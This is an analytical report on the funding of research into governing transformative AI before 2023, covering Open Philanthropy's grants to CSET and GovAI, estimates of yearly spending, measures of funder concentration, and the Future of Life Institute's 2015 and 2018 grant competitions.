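# Who funded research on governing transformative AI before 2023, and why so few did

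## What this research is and how research gets paid for

Research on governing transformative AI is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should handle artificial intelligence powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The field took shape in the 2010s at a few university centres and small nonprofits. Until the end of 2022, a handful of private donors paid for most of it. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Government research agencies and the big foundations, which pay for much other research on politics and policy, contributed little.

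### Transformative AI and its governance

"Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's term. Holden Karnofsky, its head at the time, defined it roughly in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that sets off a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He then gave three more concrete ways for a system to qualify. It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a change. It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could be an AI technology that drives such a change itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Because the definition is based on a system's effect on the world, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities.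 The term is therefore broader than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can) or "superintelligence" (one far better than people at nearly everything).

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most newcomers misunderstood the definition and imagined too small a change, perhaps because the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much milder. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They shifted far more after the original industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars, and he had a change of that size in mind.

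Scholars adopted the term slowly and used it loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) reported only that it had begun to gain traction among some scholars. The political scientist Allan Dafoe used it in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda that helped to define the field, for AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, which is a lower bar than Karnofsky's. Dafoe explained that a wider concept lets researchers join the broader conversation about AI, at some risk of distracting them from the most important effects.

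AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, norms and strategies that shape how AI is built and used. This report covers the part aimed at transformative AI, which many people in the 2010s called "AI strategy". Researchers in this area ask how much safety work firms or countries would skip to win a race to build a powerful system, when a government would take control of AI research or close it off for national security, and how rivals that agreed to slow down could check each other's compliance. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre, lists among its key papers a 2013 mathematical model of such a race, a 2020 proposal for a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any enormous profits, and a 2021 paper on lessons from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

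Governance research is easy to confuse with technical AI safety and with research on present harms. Technical AI safety is about how to build AI systems that behave as intended. Dafoe distinguishes it from governance research, which is about the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use those systems. If a computer scientist finds a method that makes a system safer, whether a company in a hurry will use it is a governance question. Research on present harms deals with problems caused by AI already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost privacy. It is harder to separate from governance research, because Dafoe's agenda also includes surveillance, inequality and job losses, each of which he thought advanced AI could push to an extreme.

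### The research groups

The Future of Humanity Institute was the oldest of the main groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including AI, and it closed in April 2024. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett set up the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, in 2011. It works on catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm to a large share of humanity, including extinction. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge studies similar risks. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They announced it in 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*.

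The other two groups specialised. Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, building on research groups he had started at Yale and Oxford. It had five full-time researchers that year. In 2021 Dafoe took a senior job at the AI company DeepMind. Oxford would not allow him to hold both posts, and GovAI left to become an independent nonprofit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in Washington in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. It was larger than the other groups from the start. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* announced a founding grant of $55 million, all from Open Philanthropy. By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff.

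### How research usually gets its money

Most academics who want public money apply to a research council, a government body that awards grants, usually by peer review. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is typical. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, programme officers send each proposal to outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning what it might do for society. NSF rules favour reviewers who know the subfields a proposal touches, so the system works best where a subfield already exists. According to NSF's *Merit Review Process*, a programme officer then weighs the reviewers' advice and makes a recommendation, and the whole process can take up to six months.

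Universities also spend money of their own, some of which, in England, comes from the state. Imperial College London's *Research Funding Landscape* describes a "dual support" system, in which the state gives competitive grants for particular projects and annual block grants that reflect the volume and quality of a university's research. Universities' own money mostly supports people their departments choose to hire, who have a fair amount of freedom to choose their topics.

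Subjects differ greatly in how much they rely on each source. The table shows each source's share of research spending at US universities in 2022, calculated from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds and R&D field*. State governments and other sources make up the remainder of each row.

| Field | Federal government | University's own funds | Nonprofits | Business |
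|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 55% | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Computer science | 68% | 20% | 3% | 5% |
| Political science | 20% | 48% | 22% | 1% |
| Law | 9% | 58% | 20% | 3% |
| Humanities | 10% | 70% | 12% | 2% |

Research on AI governance draws mostly on the subjects in the lower rows, where federal money is scarce and nonprofits pay for a fifth of the work or slightly less. Private charity is therefore a normal source of funding for this kind of scholarship. The questions are why so few donors supported AI governance research and why the other sources in the table gave it almost nothing. The figures leave out independent think tanks, which have no university budget to draw on.

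Endowed foundations fund their grants from invested wealth, usually that of a founder who has died. Their boards choose programme areas, and their staff look for projects that fit. Muehlhauser's favourite example of what this can achieve comes from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up with some 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force that produced a report by Ash Carter and others. The report reached Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president arranged. Within the year the senators had introduced legislation to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

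An individual donor can fund work simply because they believe it matters, without reviewers or a programme area. The Future of Humanity Institute started mainly thanks to a gift from the entrepreneur James Martin, as The Decoder reported in *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. Finally, companies pay for research that helps their business or reputation, either by hiring researchers or by giving grants. Their money creates a conflict of interest when the research is about how to regulate them, and GovAI did not accept any from private companies after it left Oxford.

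### Open Philanthropy and its reasons

Open Philanthropy combines these types in an unusual way. It has professional staff and written programmes, like a foundation, but it works with living donors. It came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many effective altruists also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Someone who accepts both will care a lot about events that could end civilisation or permanently set its course, even unlikely ones. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, which was enough to make it a priority. The field was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, found two small institutes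 with budgets of about $1 million each and a couple of newer organisations.

Open Philanthropy recommends grants and another body, often the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays them. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* records one such grant from May 2020, of $450,000 to bring two senior researchers and a postdoc to GovAI. A committee set the sum by pooling its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy calls its approach "hits-based giving", which accepts that many grants will fail as long as a few succeed hugely. A peer-review panel would struggle to approve the $55 million CSET grant, given the risks described in Open Philanthropy's write-up, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Useful advice on advanced AI might not yet be possible, and drawing Washington's attention to the subject could bring on regulation too early and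 do harm. Much of the case also rested on Matheny, so Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider if he left.

Muehlhauser, who handled the CSET grant, gave the fullest account of the strategy in 2020, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. He kept returning to the difficulty that nobody knew which nearer-term goals would help. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty" and worked through what it costs a donor. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. Now suppose it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and the cost doubles to $50,000 per unit. A donor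 seeking very large returns can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but grants that may do harm are much harder to accept.

The grants went mainly to four kinds of work. The first was research on how AI might develop and which nearer-term goals were worth pursuing. The second was research and advocacy for the few goals that already looked sound, such as better methods for ensuring that an advanced system works as intended. The third was building the field through scholarships, career advice and institutions like GovAI. The fourth was training and advice for governments and companies, including CSET's work and seminars for congressional staff at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank.

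It seemed to Muehlhauser that relatively few people working on AI governance shared this focus on transformative AI, and he thought their reasons understandable: the issues were speculative, lay beyond most people's planning horizon, and might be impossible to forecast even in outline or to do anything useful about until later. This is a one-sentence impression from the person who was choosing the grants, and he was describing researchers rather than funders, but every reason he listed could also deter a cautious funder. Two years earlier, Dafoe had offered a different explanation. He said the risks were neglected partly because they would fall on other countries and later generations, so nobody in particular had an incentive to pay. That fits companies and governments well but fits foundations badly, since they exist largely to fund things from which no single party profits.

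### Who counts as a funder

Any count of this field's funders depends on how one defines the field. In GovAI's annual report for 2018, Dafoe thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust (a British foundation) and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The same report mentions a $250,000 grant, shared with the researcher Baobao Zhang, from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Most of that fund's grants concerned AI already in use, so it would probably not belong on a list of those who gave because of transformative AI, though it would belong on a list of everyone who ever paid a group that studied the subject.

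CSET is the hardest case to classify, and its grant is large enough for the choice to matter. Open Philanthropy funded it out of concern about transformative AI, but much of what CSET publishes is about present-day technology and national security, and the Hewlett Foundation, a large conventional funder, also supported it. If we count grants by the donor's motive, Open Philanthropy's money belongs in the total and Hewlett's most likely does not, which makes the field look bigger and more dependent on one source. Counting by the content of the reports would exclude a good part of the money from both funders.

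Governance funding is also hard to separate from technical safety funding, because many grants paid for both. Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants it had made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for AI governance. Muehlhauser estimated that governance work received almost all the money from 22 of them, less than 35% from 11, and a share in between from the other four. He described these fractions as "just guesses". The 11 include most of the general support for the Future of Humanity Institute.

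## How much was spent, and by how many funders

Yearly spending on governance research grew from under $1 million in 2014 to more than $10 million from 2019, and most of the growth came from one grant, Open Philanthropy's to CSET. All such figures are estimates. Attempts to measure the field usually covered AI safety as a whole, including technical work, so one has to pick governance spending out of their lists, and the total varies a good deal with what counts as governance.

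### Two early surveys of funders

GiveWell's 2015 review named one funder, Elon Musk, who had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers. The review had figures for two institutes: the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety.

GiveWell's list of funders omitted Jaan Tallinn, even though the same review mentions elsewhere that he was a major donor to MIRI. GiveWell called the review a "shallow investigation", a brief look to help it decide which subjects deserved a longer one, and did not intend it to cover every funder.

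Karnofsky also reviewed the field's funders in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was about to make AI a priority. Open Philanthropy had by then contributed money to Musk's grant programme. Musk had moved on to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and was giving it time and significant funding. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. Some government funders were interested but seemed to operate under heavy constraints. The individual donors he knew of gave less or cared about different parts of the problem.

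Karnofsky was arguing for entering the field, and neglect by others was one of his three criteria for a good cause, so he had some reason to see gaps in funding. He also had reason to look hard for other donors, since money spent on what someone else would have paid for is wasted. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence about large donors in 2016 but weak evidence about small ones. Neither survey separates governance from technical work.

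### Farquhar's budgets, 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar made the first serious attempt to total yearly spending in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which first appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. He estimated how much each organisation spent per year on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines. He tried to count money in the year the work happened instead of the year a donor announced the grant.

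Some of his numbers came from published accounts and grant announcements, some from conversations, and a few were guesses. For academics on Future of Life Institute grants, he assumed the same schedule for everyone: nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. For companies, he asked around about how much time individual researchers gave to safety, then multiplied by $300,000 per researcher.

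Farquhar labeled each project, and "AI Strategy" is the label closest to governance research. The table adds up the projects with that label and compares them with his totals.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | $0.80m | $0.93m | $1.50m | $2.14m |
| All AI safety | $1.75m | $3.28m | $6.56m | $10.5m |
| Strategy as a share of the total | 46% | 28% | 23% | 20% |
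| Same share, leaving out company teams | 46% | 36% | 30% | 25% |

Strategy budgets grew, but the rest of the field grew much faster. Farquhar concluded the same and suspected that non-technical work was harder to specify and expand. He wrote that strategy budgets rose by about 20% in 2016, but his own project figures show a 61% rise. It is unclear how he got 20%. His figures show a 16% rise from 2014 to 2015, and a 25% rise in 2016 if the Strategic AI Research Centre, a new project at the Future of Humanity Institute, is left out. His broader point holds even at 61%, because total spending doubled in 2016.

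Strategy's share fell partly because companies began spending on technical safety. DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI had no safety spending in his 2014 figures and $1.6 million by 2016, all of it technical. Company researchers also cost far more than people at nonprofits, so a researcher who moved from MIRI to DeepMind raised the total without adding a person to the field. The last row of the table excludes the companies, and strategy's share still falls by almost half.

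The 46% is probably too high, because the entire 2014 figure is the Future of Humanity Institute's "macrostrategy" budget, which covered thinking about humanity's long-term prospects in general and a little technical work. In later years, the strategy label also includes a few projects that hardly look like governance, such as a Cornell grant on what computational complexity implies for scaling up AI systems.

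However, Farquhar classified a Cambridge project on value alignment and policy as "AI Ethics", though it could just as well count as governance. Adding all the ethics projects to strategy gives a combined share of 25% in 2016 and 31% in 2017. The rise depends almost entirely on forecasts of $500,000 each for the Cambridge project and for a Carnegie Mellon centre about which he had few details. He called his 2017 data "a very loose guess". The drop between 2014 and 2016 is better supported, since it appears with or without the ethics projects.

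Very few groups received the strategy money. The Future of Humanity Institute, including the new centre, received all of it in 2014 and 2015 and 80% in 2016. Dafoe's group at Yale, a forerunner of GovAI, is listed at $20,000 for 2016, but the only stated basis for that figure is "Guess".

Farquhar's method also accounts for some of the absence of conventional funders from these figures. He included projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out to him, and he left out near-term AI policy. If a political scientist on an ordinary university salary wrote a paper on AI arms races, neither the paper nor the university would appear unless somebody in the community knew of it. This probably doesn't explain much of the absence, because a major grant from a research council or a big foundation would have been hard to overlook, but he could easily have missed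 small amounts of ordinary academic support.

### Grant databases and the weight of CSET

For the years after 2017, the usual method is to add up the grants that Open Philanthropy and the other main funders publish. This involves less guessing than Farquhar's method, but it measures what donors awarded in a year, which recipients may spend over the next five. It also leaves out companies' own teams, university funds and most individual donors. Money that Open Philanthropy gives to a pooled fund, and that the fund then grants to others, must be counted only once.

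An award may also never reach the recipient. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, committed about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, but the exchange went bankrupt that November.

Estimates for the same period can therefore differ widely. The philosopher Toby Ord thought the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risks from AI in 2020. The careers charity 80,000 Hours put effective altruist spending on AI safety at about $40 million in 2019. That is less than the CSET grant alone, so 80,000 Hours must have either left that grant out or spread it over several years.

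In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded CSET $55 million over five years, more than 25 times what Farquhar had forecast for all strategy work in 2017. Spread evenly, the grant comes to $11 million a year, slightly more than his forecast for the entire AI safety field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the grant was large compared with its others, and said this was partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. It added that it still gave less each year to AI than to global health or scientific research.

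Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.92 million over three years. With the earlier award, these grants total $101.9 million. CSET reported total funds of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, but put the last increase at $42 million, about $3 million more than the grant record.

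The timing of these awards can distort a chart of the field. Open Philanthropy awarded CSET $55 million in 2019 and $46.9 million in 2021. In 2022 it gave CSET nothing new, and its grants with an obvious governance purpose came to about $11 million. Counted by year of award, governance funding fell by three-quarters from 2021 to 2022, even though CSET was still spending its earlier grants, which average about $15 million a year over 2019 to 2025. Spreading each award over its term better reflects how much research people could do, while the raw awards are more useful for seeing what the donor was deciding at the time.

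Most yearly totals depend on a small number of very large grants, and the funding for CSET is an extreme example. Up to 2024, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, while its mean was $1.67 million.

The 2022 grants are detailed enough to roughly separate governance from technical work. Open Philanthropy awarded about $72 million that year under the heading of risks from advanced AI, not counting very small grants. Judging by their titles, eight grants were plainly for governance. The largest were $4.8 million to the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank), $2.7 million to Rethink Priorities (a research nonprofit close to effective altruism), and $2.0 million to the Wilson Center for training in AI policy. The eight add up to $11.1 million, or 15% of the year's total. Some of that, including the Wilson Center's grant, paid for training rather than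 research.

Another $15.6 million went to three groups that study how AI is developing. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology got $13.3 million of it for research on AI trends and their effects. The rest went to Epoch, which tracks progress in AI, and AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy treats such research as part of its governance work. Including these three grants, governance accounts for 37% of the 2022 total.

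Most of the gap between 15% and 37% comes from the single grant to MIT. Farquhar's figures for 2016 and 2017 fall between those two percentages and rest on a different method, so nobody can say with much confidence whether governance's share of the field rose or fell between 2017 and 2022. The dollar amount spent on governance clearly grew. Even the narrow count for 2022, which includes no money for CSET, is five times Farquhar's 2017 forecast for strategy.

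Open Philanthropy's totals also include researchers whom Farquhar would have skipped, because it defines governance differently. He looked for people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Open Philanthropy will support work on more immediate policy questions by people with no interest in transformative AI, if it expects the work to improve the chances of a good outcome. Neither count would include spending by a donor who funded the same researchers for some other reason.

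### The effective number of funders

The number of funders is misleading when one of them gives nearly all the money. An organisation that gets $980,000 from one donor and $10,000 from each of two others has three funders, but losing the first would close it, while losing both of the others would cut its income by only 2%.

The effective number of funders corrects for this. Take each funder's share of the money, square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

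N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If three funders each give a third of the money, the effective number of funders is 1 / (1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 3, the same as the plain count. For the organisation with the $980,000 donor, it is 1.04. Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

GovAI is the best group to try this on because it specialises in governance and its main grants are public. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, which members of the effective altruism movement edit, lists three funders and their totals up to July 2022: Open Philanthropy (nearly $3 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (more than $600,000) and Effective Altruism Funds (more than $170,000). The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly directs Tallinn's giving, and Effective Altruism Funds is a set of funds that pool money from many donors.

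These totals match the funders' records. Open Philanthropy lists $450,000 in general support from 2020 and $2,537,600 for field building, a total of $2,987,600. The larger grant covered two years, and Open Philanthropy said GovAI would use it for research and to develop a pipeline of people who wanted to enter the field.

The second total, $608,000, combines funding from two donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $591,000 from Tallinn. The fund's earlier *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $17,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur.

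The third funder was the Long-Term Future Fund, the part of Effective Altruism Funds that supports work on the long-run future. *July 2021*, a payout report from the fund by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists a $177,000 grant to set GovAI up as an independent nonprofit.

The three funders' shares of GovAI's funding are then 79.2%, 16.1% and 4.7%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.655, and one divided by 0.655 is 1.53, so GovAI's funding was about as diverse as if it had come from 1.5 funders giving equal amounts.

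Several grants are missing from that calculation:

- Tallinn gave $253,000 in the first half of 2021, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to two researchers, Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, who were studying AI governance together with GovAI.
- The Long-Term Future Fund gave $231,608 in October 2021, according to ARM Fund's *Noemi Dreksler*, for surveys of public and expert opinion on AI that Dreksler carried out with Dafoe and others.
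- GovAI had asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $257,000 to set up the nonprofit, and a funder whom Bergal and colleagues do not name paid the other $80,000.
- While GovAI was still part of the Future of Humanity Institute, it had money from the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. It also benefited from Open Philanthropy's support for the institute as a whole.

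The first three items are easy to add. The last is the hardest to estimate because nobody has published how much of the institute's budget went to governance. Including it would bring in both new funders and more Open Philanthropy money.

The Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 from Tallinn in the first half of 2021 and was due to receive another $1.4 million in the second. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's income in 2022. The table shows the effect of the extreme assumption that all the fund's money for GovAI originally came from Open Philanthropy, and includes CSET for comparison. CSET's other large donor was the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* records a two-year grant of $2 million in November 2019 for research on AI and cybersecurity.

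| What is counted | Total | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, three main funders to July 2022 | $3.8m | 1.5 |
| GovAI, treating the Long-Term Future Fund's money as Open Philanthropy's | $3.8m | 1.4 |
| GovAI, adding the Trager and Barnhart, Dreksler and unnamed funder's grants | $4.3m | 1.9 |
| CSET, Open Philanthropy and Hewlett to 2021 | $103.9m | 1.04 |
| GovAI's three main funders and CSET's two, together | $107.7m | 1.05 |

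GovAI's effective number of funders stays below two however the doubtful grants are treated. Adding CSET lowers the number almost to one, because CSET's funding is so much larger than everyone else's. A figure for the whole field would likewise depend mainly on whether it included CSET. Outside CSET, governance research had slightly more varied funders than the headline totals suggest, but the amounts were small compared with what Open Philanthropy spent in Washington.

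The measure also assumes that funders are independent of one another, and these were not. Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund when it made the GovAI grant, worked at Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, helped to recommend grants in both of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 rounds. A researcher rejected by one funder could apply to the other two, but might well be judged by some of the same people.

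## The Future of Life Institute's Musk-funded grants

For a few years the Future of Life Institute looked as if it might become a second large funder of research on governing transformative AI. It awarded $8.7 million through two open competitions, in 2015 and 2018, mostly with Elon Musk's money, and about a quarter went to governance research. Musk did not fund a third round. In 2021 the institute received a gift worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, but very little of it reached governance researchers before 2023.

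### Musk's pledge and the 2015 call

The Future of Life Institute began in 2014 as a small, mostly volunteer group under the physicist Max Tegmark. In January 2015 it brought 79 people to Puerto Rico, at Tallinn's expense, to discuss the future of AI. An open letter followed that called for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, this agreement among experts moved Musk to commit $10 million.

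Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Musk advised, said in its announcement of his gift that most of the money would go to technical research (CSER, 2015). The rest was for AI research involving fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

The Future of Life Institute opened its call for proposals on 22 January, offering about $6 million for projects of up to three years. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) gives a rough expected split: 50% for computer science, 20% for policy, 15% for law, ethics and economics, and 15% for education. The institute would prioritize research on keeping AI beneficial even if its abilities came to greatly exceed those of the time. Work on nearer-term problems also qualified if it was likely to be a first step towards solving long-term ones. The suggested topics outside computer science included liability for autonomous systems, bans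 on some autonomous weapons, and how a society with few jobs could flourish.

Applicants could ask for a project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 or a centre grant of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million. The institute wanted centres only for AI policy and forecasting. A centre would map the policies worth studying, from company guidelines to binding global rules, and choose criteria for judging them, such as whether anyone could verify compliance and whether the policies would stifle useful technology. It would then work out which policies did best, which meant forecasting how AI would develop under each. This agenda is close to what Dafoe called AI governance three years later.

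### How the panel chose

Applicants had a little over five weeks to submit a short summary, a rough budget and a CV. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, counted about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total, and called the response overwhelming given the short notice and unusual topic. Reviewers screened the summaries and invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May. Research plans could be up to 15 pages for a project or 20 for a centre.

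Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals in confidence, much as they would for a research council. The main criterion was expected impact per dollar, so reviewers could favour a project that would probably fail if its success would matter enough. A panel met in late June to rank the proposals, and the institute announced 37 awards on 1 July. About one in eight of all applicants, and around half of those who reached the second stage, received funding.

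Open Philanthropy had followed the competition closely in case good proposals went without funding. It saw this as the first set of grants aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth their time. Howie Lempel, one of its programme officers, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave several promising proposals unfunded. In May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. After attending the panel's meeting, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest.

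The top-up also got around a requirement that the institute pay out Musk's gift evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel had picked projects costing $2 million in the first year, including $500,000 for one-year projects, the rest would have needed only $1.5 million in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million of Musk's $6 million unused. Open Philanthropy's money had no such requirement, so it could pay for short projects. Its staff also asked some teams to spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed.

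Musk supplied about five-sixths of the money available for the round, which was the main alternative to Open Philanthropy funding. Open Philanthropy itself supplied the rest, so the effective number of funders was 1.4.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's decisions and thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety. Its view is useful because the largest award went partly to CSER, which had Musk as an adviser and shared a founder, Tallinn, with the institute. But Open Philanthropy was not an independent observer, because it had helped with the process and was paying for some of the awards.

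Open Philanthropy had several complaints about the process. The institute was trying to raise money from Open Philanthropy while also advising it on the proposals, and so had an incentive to present them favourably. The schedule was tight. The institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants thought about withdrawing because a grant that small hardly justified writing a long proposal. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages, possibly for this reason.

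These complaints make it harder to interpret the $100 million in requests. The figure overstates how much excellent work was waiting for money, since Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from the institute's poll of reviewers. But larger grants and more time to apply might have attracted better proposals. The total also covers every subject in the call, so it does not measure demand for governance funding.

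### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the 2015 round range from $6.5 million to $11 million. The $11 million figure covers the whole programme, with about $7 million for the 37 teams and $4 million of Musk's money that the institute was keeping for later. The $7 million roughly matches what the institute had available to spend that year, which was $6 million from Musk and $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy.

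The individual awards add up to less than that. *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 annual report, lists the amounts of all 37, which total $6,704,830. Musk's rule about even spending may account for the gap. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. This could be the amount the institute eventually paid, since teams with multi-year grants received later instalments only if their work went well, but that is a guess. The shares below use the itemised list.

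### Governance awards in the 2015 round

The table sorts the policy and strategy awards by two definitions. The narrow definition covers policy, strategy and forecasting for AI far more capable than the systems of 2015. The broad definition adds work on the law, ethics and economic effects of AI in general.

| Lead researcher | Subject | Amount | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre | $1,500,000 | Narrow |
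| Owen Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism | Which AI safety work to do first | $119,670 | Narrow |
| Seth Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Safer routes to superintelligence | $100,000 | Narrow |
| Katja Grace, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI Impacts, a forecasting project | $49,310 | Narrow |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | $180,000 | Broad only |
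| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 | Broad only |
| Michael Wooldridge, Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 | Broad only |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Legal liability for autonomous systems | $116,974 | Broad only |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | The transition to an AI economy | $76,318 | Broad only |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | A summit on AI and the future of work | $69,000 | Broad only |

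Governance received $1,768,980, or 26% of the round, under the narrow definition. Under the broad one it received $2,473,190, or 37%, close to the 35% the institute had expected to spend on policy, law, ethics and economics. Some awards are hard to classify. Counting Michael Wellman's $200,000 for a study of AI threats to the financial system, for instance, would raise the broad share to 40%.

The Oxford-Cambridge centre affects governance's share far more than any of these borderline cases. Its award was the largest in the round, at the top of the range the institute had offered. Without it, governance's share of the remaining money would be 5% by the narrow definition. The centre also did technical work. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a £1 million grant for "policy and technical research" by a team of computer scientists,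 mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts. If half the centre's money went to technical research, governance's share of the round falls to 15% by the narrow definition and 26% by the broad one.

More than nine-tenths of the narrow total went to groups in Oxford and Cambridge, mostly to the Future of Humanity Institute and its partner, CSER. The competition therefore did more to enlarge existing groups than to start new ones, at least in research on transformative AI. The broad awards were small and spread over six universities. The seven project grants in the table averaged $103,000, enough to pay for part of one person's time for a few years but not for a research group. The other 25 projects in the round averaged $161,000.

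Baum's project was typical of governance research on superintelligence at this stage. Baum planned to break down the development of superintelligence into steps, estimate how likely each was, and calculate how much a given action would reduce the danger, such as a government requiring researchers to build in safety measures. Baum would use fault trees, diagrams engineers use to trace which combinations of failures lead to an accident. Cotton-Barratt's model was meant to help donors and policymakers by comparing safety work that would be useful if advanced AI came soon with work that made sense only if it came late.

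Roff's grant addressed a more immediate problem. Governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, Roff would define the phrase and build a free database of semi-autonomous weapons, and the organisation Article 36 would take the results to diplomats. The grant counts only under the broad definition because the project summary stresses that AI in weapons was "not a problem for the distant future". Asaro's grant is harder to classify because Asaro studied who should be liable for harm caused by autonomous systems, including both shopping assistants and systems beyond current abilities.

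### The 2018 round

The institute opened a second, narrower competition in December 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explains that many new groups and funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but most were concentrating on fairly short-term issues. The institute therefore limited the round to artificial general intelligence. Applicants had to address it directly or show that their work was a necessary stepping stone.

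This should have suited researchers on transformative AI governance, but other changes worked against them. The institute offered no centre grants this time, only project grants of about $50,000 to $400,000. It expected to spend about 70% of the money on computer science and related technical fields, and the other 30% on policy, economics, law, ethics, sociology, education and outreach combined.

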